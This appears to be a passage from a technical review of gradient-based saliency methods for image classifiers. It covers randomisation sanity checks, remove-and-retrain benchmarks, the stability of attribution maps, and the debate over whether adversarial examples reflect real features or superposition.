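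Artificial images can also make a method look better than it is. Planted features tend to be conspicuous, and Clark and colleagues found that attribution methods highlight a conspicuous mark whether or not the network has learned anything from it. A method can therefore highlight a planted tag just because it is conspicuous, and then miss a faint but informative texture in an ordinary photograph.

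## Tests on networks trained on ordinary images

Researchers have no correct saliency map to compare against for an ordinary photograph, so they test for properties that a faithful map should have. For example, the map should change when the network changes, and removing the highest-ranked pixels should worsen the prediction more than removing others. Plain gradients do well on some of these tests and badly on others.

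### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some attribution methods produce maps very similar to the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any neural network. A map that outlines a bird can therefore look convincing even if it contains no information about the network.

They proposed two tests to detect such maps. In one, they replaced the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random numbers, starting at the output and working back to the input in 17 stages. At each stage they compared the new map with the original. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true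 labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which produces much sharper pictures, gave almost the same maps no matter how many layers were random. Its maps did change when the labels were shuffled, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

The results for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients depended on how the maps were compared. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by magnitude stayed similar. But with the signs included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Multiplying by the image can produce this pattern. Suppose 80% of the pixels in a picture of a digit are black, with value 0, and we multiply the picture by two unrelated lists of random numbers. If we ignore signs, the two products have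 a rank correlation of about 0.98, because the black pixels tie for the lowest rank in both. With the signs included, the correlation is about 0.

Even the plain gradient of an untrained network can show outlines. Adebayo and colleagues consider a network that applies one filter of 3 by 3 pixels across the image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. The derivative at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. The same ones are active throughout an even patch of sky, so the derivative is constant there, but it changes at an edge. So a recognisable outline in a gradient map is not evidence that the network has learned anything about the object.

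These tests are easy for a derivative to pass, because replacing a function with a random one nearly always changes its gradient. In the hospital-tag experiments described earlier, plain gradients highlighted the tag about as strongly in networks that ignored it as in networks that relied on it.

### Does failing the randomisation test disqualify a method?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a saliency method can fail a sanity check because of the images used. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a map that highlights the digit could be right for a trained network and still look much like the map for a random one.

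They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect which images were incomplete. In another, they placed two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, side by side in random order. Only one of the two came from the five classes that determined the label. On both tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. On the paired photographs, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the espresso and left the baboon mostly dark.

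The last result seems to conflict with BlockMNIST, where plain gradients were large on the irrelevant block too. But Yona and Greenfeld judged their results from example maps, without a score over the whole test set, so their evidence against leakage is weaker than the evidence for it. Their results show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but they don't make its maps more useful on ordinary photographs, where undoing the training hardly changed them.

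In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of a photograph with blurred versions, one at a time, and measured how far the network's probability for its answer fell. It fell further for regions chosen by guided backpropagation than for those chosen by plain gradients, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worst on the randomisation test.

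Part of the explanation is that the randomisation test rewards noise. Structural similarity, one of the measures for comparing maps, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. For unrelated maps the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh random numbers each time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Plain gradient maps are noisy, so some of their success may come from the noise.

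Randomising the top layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, nothing above them can respond to it. Strong activations also tend to remain influential under random weights. Binder and colleagues compare two groups of activations of equal size, one at least ten times as strong as the other. When the strong group's total contribution to a neuron is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, the logits before and after randomising one layer were still clearly correlated. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same too.

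Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether a map depends on the weights at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. Their own comparison also has a weakness, because a map could do well just by locating the object. Blurring the object would probably harm any competent classifier, and an edge detector might locate it in many photographs.

### Removing pixels and retraining

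Deleting pixels also creates pictures unlike any the network has seen. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on such pictures reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed to classify the pictures, so most of the drop came from the pictures' unfamiliar appearance.

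The *remove and retrain* test, or ROAR, ranks the pixels of every training and test image with an attribution method, replaces the top-ranked share with the average colour, and trains five new networks from scratch on the result. A good ranking should cause a large fall in accuracy. One experiment used artificial data with four informative inputs out of sixteen and the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Without retraining, removing the useless inputs still reduced accuracy quickly. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the inputs were gone and informative ones began to be removed.

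The table gives the new networks' accuracy after 90% of the pixels were removed. Birdsnap is a set of bird photographs, and Food 101 is a set of pictures of food. Lower accuracy indicates a better ranking.

| Ranking of the pixels | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65% | 84.54% | 76.68% |
| Random | 38.12% | 68.37% | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 44.33% | 69.58% | 65.94% |
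| Plain gradient | 56.08% | 78.36% | 66.75% |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.76% | 75.69% | 70.38% |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.30% | 80.87% | 68.20% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40% | 8.34% | 11.09% |

Plain gradients did worse than random on all three collections. But ranking pixels this way keeps the signs of the derivatives, so the 10% of pixels that remain are those with the most negative derivatives. A saliency map ranks by magnitude and would have put many of them near the top. Hooker and colleagues also tried squaring the derivatives, which gives the same order as ranking by magnitude, and gradients then did slightly better than random.

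They also tried keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest. On Birdsnap, keeping the 10% with the most positive derivatives gave 57.51% accuracy, compared with 37.24% for a random 10%. The most negative 10% gave 56.08%. Pixels at both ends of the ranking therefore predict the label much better than random pixels do. The usual summary, that gradients are no better than chance, omits this result. The result also suggests why DiffROAR, which subtracts one end's accuracy from the other's, could be close to zero even when a map contains useful information, at least if the ranking is signed.

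SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared derivatives over 15 noisy copies of the picture. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which keeps the signs, did worse than random. The mean of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the mean, and for many images the mean was comparatively small. Derivatives in a region can therefore largely cancel across the copies while their typical size remains informative. Removing the pixels that SmoothGrad-Squared ranked highest seemed to remove whole objects. Hooker and colleagues had no explanation for this.

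### What the new network can learn from the holes

A retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as well as the values of the remaining ones. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a task whose label is "left" or "right", depending on where an object is. A perfect map marks the object's pixels, and removing those pixels leaves a hole on the correct side. The retrained network can get the label from the hole's position, so accuracy stays high and the perfect map gets a bad score.

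They separate the two sources of information with the identity

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′),

where C is the class, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the altered picture. I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The left side limits the accuracy a new network can reach. On the right, the first term is the label information in the altered picture for someone who already knows the mask, and the second is the label information in the mask itself. The last term is what the mask would add for someone who has already seen the altered picture. If every hole has the same recognisable colour, the mask is visible in the picture, so the last term is zero and nothing offsets the information in the mask. In the left-or-right example, the mask alone provides one full bit, enough for perfect accuracy.

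Rong and colleagues therefore replace the removed pixels with values that make their positions hard to detect. In their version of the test, called ROAD, the rankings of methods were more consistent whether the most important or the least important pixels were removed first. Retraining also made little difference to the results, so they could skip it and reduce computation by up to 99%.

Hiding the holes does not remove every effect of the mask's shape. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing 90% of a bird photograph at random. A retrained network was 61.95% accurate when scattered pixels were removed and 5.33% accurate when a single rectangular block was removed. Neighbouring pixels resemble one another, so the pixels that remain after scattered removal can substitute for the missing ones, whereas a block hides whole parts of the bird.

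A method can therefore improve its score by producing smoother maps. Song and colleagues blurred maps from several methods before using them to remove pixels. Blurring adds no information about the network, since it uses only the original map, yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons using ROAR and in 78 of 81 using ROAD. Across methods, the smoothness of the masks accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

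Plain gradients produce speckled masks, which puts them at a disadvantage in these tests regardless of how well they describe the network. SmoothGrad-Squared may likewise succeed partly because it removes compact areas. A poor ROAR score is therefore weak evidence about what the original network uses, though this does not show that the pixels with the largest derivatives matter most for the label.

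### Shifting every input by a constant

Plain gradients pass the constant-shift test from *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, mentioned at the start. It compares two networks with the same weights, one for digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other for the same digits with values from −1 to 0. The first-layer biases of the second network compensate for the shift:

b₂ = b₁ − w·m,

where b₁ and b₂ are the biases of a neuron in the two networks, w its weights and m the shift. Guided backpropagation passes too, because it depends only on the weights and activations, which stay the same.

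Gradient times input fails, as in the earlier example, and so does Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. A black baseline fixes Integrated Gradients here, because the value for black shifts from 0 to −1 with the rest of the image. But when a picture of a checkered box was added to every digit image as the shift, the box appeared in the attribution maps even with a black baseline.

The failures are less damaging than they look, because zero means black in the first network and white in the second. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline measures contribution relative to black for the first network and relative to white for the second, so the results should differ. Shifting the baseline along with the picture would also have prevented the failure with the checkered box, since the difference between them would have stayed the same. The test mainly shows that a user has to choose the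 baseline as a picture, not as a number. A plain gradient avoids this mistake because it needs no baseline, but it does not measure contribution.

### Small changes that alter the map

Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues showed that an attacker can change the attribution map for an image without changing the network's predicted class. The attacker searches for a small perturbation that alters the map as much as possible, for example by changing which pixels rank highest.

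How easily this works for gradients depends on the function's curvature. For a small perturbation r,

∇f(x + r) ≈ ∇f(x) + Hr,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Suppose that the slope along some direction is zero and the curvature along it is 1,000. A step of 0.01 then changes the slope by 10 but the output by only 0.05. The map can change drastically while the prediction hardly moves.

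The curvature of a ReLU network is concentrated at the kinks, where the slope jumps. Dombrowski and colleagues proposed in 2019 to replace ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve of similar shape:

softplus(t) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βt)).

Its slope also rises from 0 to 1, but never faster than β/4 per unit of t. With β = 10, changing a single neuron's input by 0.01 changes the slope by at most 0.025, whereas the slope of a ReLU can change by 1 for an arbitrarily small step. However, replacing the activations can reduce the network's performance.

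Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, found that ordinary training can have a similar effect if the learning rate, which scales each weight update, is large enough. Near a minimum of the loss with curvature λ in the weights, an update with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ = 30, a learning rate of 0.05 gives a factor of −0.5 and training settles into the minimum, but a learning rate of 0.1 gives −2 and each update moves the weights further away. Large learning rates therefore favour minima where the loss is flatter in the weights.

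The researchers prove that this flatness carries over to the input if the loss is smooth, training is close to convergence, and a ratio involving the size of the activations and their sensitivity to the input does not fall as the learning rate rises. In tests with a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, larger learning rates made gradient maps steadier with almost no extra computation, while penalising curvature directly took about four times as long. The improvement did not reliably extend to maps made from a transformer's attention weights, because attention's softmax limits how stable these maps can be.

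If the learning rate affects how stable the maps are, the same attribution method can look reliable on one network and fragile on another of the same design. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that stability tests often expose a weakness in the network and not in the method. These tests treat two pictures as similar if they look alike to people, but the network may respond to them very differently, and a faithful map should then change too. In one example, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies when the noise was at most 0.05 per pixel value, and 85% when it was at most 0.06.

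They propose comparing maps only between pictures that are close to each other and have nearly the same logit for the predicted class. To find such pictures, they train a separate image generator for each test image. This excludes cases in which the network's score has changed substantially, but it cannot completely separate the method's behavior from the network's. In the example with a curvature of 1,000, the two outputs differ by only 0.05, so the pictures could count as similar. But their correct gradients differ by 10, so a gradient that stayed the same would be wrong.

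An unstable gradient can therefore still be a correct measure of the network's sensitivity at a given picture. But it may hold only for tiny changes to that picture, so it may be a poor guide to how the network treats all the others that look like it.

### Are the speckles real?

The speckles in a gradient map reflect the network's actual derivatives, which backpropagation computes exactly, apart from rounding. But Binder and colleagues call the gradient of a deep network highly varying and largely decoupled from the actual prediction. They cite 2017 work by David Balduzzi and colleagues on *shattered gradients*, which showed that the gradients of ReLU networks statistically resemble random noise.

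A small construction shows how depth can produce such gradients. Two ReLU neurons can compute a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as the input goes from ½ to 1. Each further layer applies the same function to the previous layer's output, which doubles the number of straight pieces. After ten layers there are 1,024 pieces, whose slopes alternate between 1,024 and −1,024, though the output stays between 0 and 1. The derivative changes sign about four times within a single brightness step of a standard image file. As with the fine wave added to the loss earlier, the derivative at any one point does not predict the effect of a visible change.

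Trained networks need not be this extreme. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, examined whether the speckles in their gradient maps come from sharp changes in the learned function. They measured the graininess of a map with its *expected frequency*,

EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω,

where ω is a spatial frequency and S(ω) is the strength of that frequency in the map. Broad patches have low frequencies, and differences between neighbouring pixels have high ones. They then proved a link between two kinds of rapid variation. In data where neighbouring inputs are strongly correlated, as in photographs, a function that changes more sharply as the pixel values change also has a gradient map with more fine grain across the picture.

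One experiment compared networks that differed only in how smooth their activation functions were, using four image datasets with ten random starts each. On average, the gradient maps were grainier when the activation was closer to an ordinary ReLU. This supports the view that the speckles in these maps accurately reflect the network's function, since changing the function removed some of them while the attribution method stayed the same.

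Mehrpanah and colleagues go further and describe the speckles as evidence that the network relies on high-frequency information for its predictions, which the experiment does not quite establish. The cleaner maps come from a different network, one with smoother activations. They show that training can produce a less jagged function, but not that the original network's answers depended on the jagged parts. Testing that dependence would require removing fine detail from the pictures, or from the function, and checking whether the answers change.

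Smoothing an explanation, as SmoothGrad does, gives a cleaner map, but of a different function from the one the network computes. Mehrpanah and colleagues call this difference the *explanation gap* and measure it by how much the smoothing lowers the expected frequency. Training a smoother network avoids much of the gap, because its plain gradients already look cleaner and need less processing, but this only helps someone who can still choose which network to use.

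### Why one test can contradict another

A network that copies the first of three equal pixels, like the earlier function that copies one of two equal inputs, has the gradient (1, 0, 0). Random weights would give a different gradient, so it passes the randomisation test. Adding a constant to every pixel and adjusting the bias leaves the gradient unchanged, so it also passes the shift test. Small perturbations cannot change the gradient because the function is linear. Deleting the first pixel would ruin this network's predictions, but a new network trained without that pixel can copy the second and be just as accurate. The gradient therefore does no better than a random ranking when networks are retrained after deletion, although it describes the original network perfectly.

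## Do adversarial perturbations carry real features?

Retraining, which the deletion tests also used, can show what perturbations contain. If a new network learns to recognise ordinary photographs from images whose only correct link to their labels is an adversarial perturbation, the perturbations must contain something that predicts the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) ran this experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that networks are vulnerable because they are sensitive to patterns that help to classify new images but that people cannot see.

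### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues treat a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if it is correlated with the label:

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over the data. It is *robustly useful* if it stays correlated when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation r for each image:

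E[min_r y·f(x + r)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A useful, *non-robust* feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose one input value is u = y, another is v = 0.05y, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1. The features u and 20v both predict the label perfectly, with an average y·f(x) of 1. Under attack, the average for u falls only to 0.9, but the average for 20v falls to −1, so 20v always predicts the wrong class.

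Ordinary training does not penalize a classifier for using such a feature. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes that are normally distributed around opposite means, μ and −μ, with the same covariance matrix Σ. The best classifier has the weights Σ⁻¹μ. If the means are ±(1, 0.1) and the two independent inputs have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, the weights are (1, 10). The inputs are equally informative, but the classifier is ten times as sensitive to the second because its signal is a tenth the size. Adding the second input to the first raises accuracy from 84% to 92% but reduces the distance from a class mean to the boundary from 1 to 0.2. In Tanay and Griffin's example of a tilted boundary, the steep direction was useless for the task, whereas here it improves accuracy.

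### Training on images with the wrong labels

The main experiment tests whether ordinary image collections contain such features:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. Pick a target class for each training image, and follow the loss gradient in small steps until the network assigns the image to that class. The l2 length of the perturbation may not exceed a fixed limit.
3. Label the altered image with the target class.
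4. Train a new network from scratch on these altered images, and test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

The perturbation limit for CIFAR-10 was 0.5, or about two brightness steps per pixel value on average. A person looking through the new training set would see ordinary pictures with wrong labels.

In one version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose the target class at random, so the object in the original picture gave no information about the new label. In the other, they always used the next class on the list, so every dog, for example, was labelled "frog". The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects.

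| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The next-class result is lower than the random one but more informative, because the new network could have fitted its next-class training labels by recognising the visible object and answering with the next class. A network that did this would misclassify almost every test image. Ilyas and colleagues found that the network's answers matched this rule on only 16.2% of test images, so it had learned more from the perturbations than from the visible objects.

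They repeated the experiment with perturbations made for a robust network, which changes this small rarely fool. The new network scored 5.8% on the true labels and agreed with the next-class rule on 65.5% of images, so it did learn the misleading rule when the perturbations were uninformative.

The effect does not seem to be limited to one test set or one laboratory. On CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later, the networks reached 55% accuracy with random targets and 44% with next-class targets. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, two commentators who were sceptical at first, each reproduced the result with their own code.

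The perturbations come from following the first network's loss gradient, so that gradient must point partly along patterns that predict the label in unaltered photographs. A speckled gradient map can accurately show something the network uses, even if nobody can see what it is. Ilyas and colleagues warn that methods that make explanations look more natural may hide these patterns, and that no explanation of a network that uses them can be both faithful and meaningful to people.

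The experiment shows that networks are sensitive to these patterns and that the patterns carry information about the label, but it does not measure how much they contribute to ordinary decisions. A network could be very sensitive to a pattern that rarely determines its answer. The paper's robust network, which has to work largely without such patterns, was still 90.83% accurate on CIFAR-10, so most of the dataset's images can be classified without them.

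### Changing the data instead of the training

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile patterns from the data. For each training image x, they started from an unrelated training image and altered it to minimise

‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂,

where x_r is the altered image and g gives the activations of a robust network's last hidden layer. They gave x_r the label of x. The properties that the robust network uses now match the label, while everything else in the picture comes from the unrelated image and should tell nothing about it. As a control, they built a second dataset in the same way from an ordinary network. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images, unaltered and under attacks with two limits on l2 length.

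| Training | Unaltered | Up to 0.25 | Up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images built from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images built from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The first three rows differ only in their training data, so the data have a causal effect on vulnerability, and the random starting weights discussed earlier cannot be the whole cause. But at the larger limit, ordinary training on the "robust" images recovers less than a third of the robustness that adversarial training gives.

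Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that even this partial robustness is fragile. Under AutoAttack, a combination of strong attacks, they measured about 19% accuracy for perturbations of length 0.5. This fell to 8% when they trained without randomly flipping and cropping the images. When attackers could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, accuracy was about 12%. They conclude that changing the data alone is not enough for reliable robustness.

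### Perturbations that teach nothing

If separate networks learn the same fragile patterns, a perturbation that reverses those patterns should fool all of them, which would explain the transfer that Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed images to fool one ResNet-50 and trained networks of five designs on the resulting next-class dataset. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the perturbations. This correlation covers only five designs, but another experiment tests the link more strongly.

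Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for perturbations that would fool one network and no others. The search minimised

loss(f, x + r, t) + average over i of loss(f_i, x + r, y),

where f is the network under attack, t the target class, y the true class and f_1 to f_10 are ten other networks trained from different random weights. The first term pushes f towards the wrong answer, and the second keeps the other ten on the right one. The table compares these perturbations with the usual kind for an l2 limit of 2.5 on CIFAR-10. The last two rows repeat the next-class experiment.

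| Measurement | Usual search | Nakkiran's search |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Gives a newly trained network the same wrong answer | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Accuracy on true labels after training on the perturbed images | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Agreement with the next-class rule after that training | 27.3% | 70.8% |

The new network was not among the ten in the search, so the perturbations exploit something specific to f. They are just as effective against f as ordinary adversarial perturbations, but another network can learn almost nothing from them that applies to real images.

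Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile pattern in the data. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. But after a ResNet18 was trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to alter its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. To fit the wrong labels, the network apparently had to become very sensitive to small pixel changes, and this sensitivity reflects nothing useful about black and white images.

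Nakkiran also objects to the definition of non-robust features. For any robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real data, so every dataset contains "non-robust features" in the formal sense. The loan score with the bank's added tax term is an example, since it combines a useful part with a useless, fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition does not fully capture the idea, but argue that the next-class experiment rules out this kind of feature as the explanation. An attack on such a feature would alter only the useless part, so a network trained on the altered data would associate the useful part with the wrong label.

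In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Their original paper acknowledges other causes in a footnote, although its title suggests there are none. They also point out that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer between networks, and that networks trained on them do not generalize to ordinary images, which is what they would expect if transfer depends on shared features.

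Both sides can therefore be right about the same network. Its loss gradient may combine a part that other networks share, which contains label information, with a part specific to that network. A gradient map does not separate the two, but testing the perturbation on independently trained networks gives some indication of which part dominates.

### Could the labels be doing the teaching?

Two other commentators questioned whether the new network learned from fragile patterns. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) suggests that perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. With random target labels, cats perturbed towards "cat" have a value of 1.1, and cats perturbed towards "dog" have 0.9. The difference is small, but higher values still go with the label "cat", and nothing else about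 the feature predicts the label.

Goh trained a linear classifier on only the ten features of a robust linear model. It reached 23.5% accuracy with the random-target data, so leakage could account for part of the result on that data, and nonlinear features might leak more. With the next-class data it reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. In that data, the visible object strongly favors learning the wrong rule, and this effect outweighs any leakage, so leakage cannot easily explain the 43.7%.

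Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even when the images are unperturbed. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes, collected the 18,768 training images that it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the test images. In another experiment, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothes as digits, and a new network trained on those pictures recognised 91.04% of handwritten digits. Wallace explains these results as *distillation*, in which the new network learns how the first one classifies from its answers, including its mistakes.

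Engstrom and colleagues reply that if the first network's mistakes came only from patterns that do not generalise, a network that copied it would generalise badly too. Nakkiran's experiment also counts against distillation as a complete explanation. The new labels matched the attacked network's answers on 99.3% of those images, yet training on them gave 2.8% accuracy. Accuracy therefore also depends on what the perturbations contain.

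### Features that only classifiers learn

Li and colleagues accept that the patterns help ordinary classifiers but doubt that they are "real" features, because they think a truly useful feature should also help networks trained in other ways. They compared ordinary training with three methods that learn from images without labels: recognising altered versions of the same picture (contrastive learning), filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They trained networks with each method on the "robust" and "non-robust" image collections, then added a linear classifier to test what the networks had learned. To allow for differences between methods, they divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy on the original images.

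On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust images and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the ratio for non-robust images was 0.645 with ordinary training and 0.141 with noise removal, compared with 0.880 and 0.861 for robust images.

Adversarial examples also transferred well between different designs of ordinary classifier but poorly between training methods, even for networks of the same design. Perturbations that raised the contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%, whereas perturbations aimed at the classification loss lowered it to 0.78%. The separation is not absolute, since a simpler attack that pushed the network's internal representation of the image away from the original lowered accuracy to 33.20%.

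The fragile patterns must already be present in ordinary photographs, because a network that learned them reached 63.3% accuracy on unaltered test images. Li and colleagues compare the patterns to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in training images so that a network associates it with a class. But a planted mark does not occur in unaltered test images, so learning it could not produce that accuracy.

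The poor results with the other methods may reflect those methods more than the patterns. A network trained to fill in or clean up a picture mainly needs to represent its visible content, which in the non-robust collection is an unrelated image. Such a network may drop a faint pattern that a network trained on labels would keep. The results do suggest that sensitivity to these patterns depends partly on what a network was trained to do, not only on the data.

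### More features than dimensions

A different explanation starts from how networks store what they have learned. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied networks that pack many unrelated concepts into the same neurons. The usual assumption in this work is that a layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. A layer of 20 neurons has room for only 20 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can represent many more features if their directions overlap and few are active at once. This is *superposition*, and its cost is *interference*, since activating one feature slightly activates those that overlap with it. If feature i has activation a_i and direction v_i, of length 1, then reading feature j from the layer gives

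a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_i·v_j),

where the sum is the interference.

Suppose 100 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1. An ordinary picture might fully activate three of them, which adds 0.3 to the measured value of feature j, and the network can cancel that with a bias. An attacker who raises all 100 by 0.1 adds 1, as much as feature j at full strength. This is Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, applied to features instead of pixels.

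Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on a task with a known rule. Each input contains numbers, most of them zero, that count as evidence for the classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A linear network passes the input through a hidden layer with fewer neurons than there are classes. Because the rule is known, the researchers could check whether a perturbation changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

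A small example shows how interference can cause such an error. Suppose the inputs x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ each measure the evidence for one of four classes, and a hidden layer of two neurons represents the classes by the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The logits for classes 1 and 2 are then x₁ − x₃ and x₂ − x₄. For the input (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0), these are 0.6 and 0.4, and the network correctly outputs class 1. Changing the input to (0.53, 0.47, 0.07, 0) makes them 0.46 and 0.47, so the network outputs class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence. The error occurs because the network subtracts the evidence for class 3 from the logit for class 1, even though that evidence is irrelevant to whether class 1 has more evidence than class 2.

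Stevinson and colleagues found causal evidence for this mechanism in the artificial task. When they made the hidden layer as wide as the number of classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Adding classes while keeping the width fixed steadily lowered accuracy under attack. When they forced one class's direction to be perpendicular to the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change its inputs.

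The perturbations found by search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the direction that the theory predicts, where 1 means identical directions. This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. The predicted direction is the input gradient of the difference between two logits. In a linear network, that gradient is the most effective direction under an l2 limit with or without superposition.

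They also varied how the inputs occurred together and measured how often attacks transferred between networks trained from different random weights. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their directions differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were active in pairs, 33% transferred. When a common cycle governed all the inputs, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. Correlations in the data therefore causally affect transfer in this task, apparently by changing how the directions are arranged.

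### Superposition in image networks

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the logits. For every class except the original and the target, they compared a perturbation's effect on the logit with the effect predicted from the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two neurons in the narrow layer and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 neurons to 0.34 with 100.

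The researchers controlled the width, so its effect on the correlation is causal. But the correlation describes the form of an attack, not how easily it succeeds. Part of the correlation also follows from geometry, because an attack on a layer of two neurons can move in very few directions. In their networks without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. This suggests more interference but does not establish that weight decay made the networks easier to fool.

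In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) make the stronger claim that superposition may be the primary cause. Their small networks compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how rarely features were active, since networks pack in more features when few occur together. More superposition generally made the reconstruction easier to disrupt, although vulnerability dipped where features were arranged in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Conversely, adversarial training reduced superposition, and a robust network they examined closely had about half as much interference as an ordinary one.

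The results in both directions are causal, but the first is harder to interpret because changing how often features occur also changes the networks' test data. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should, if anything, make their estimate too low.

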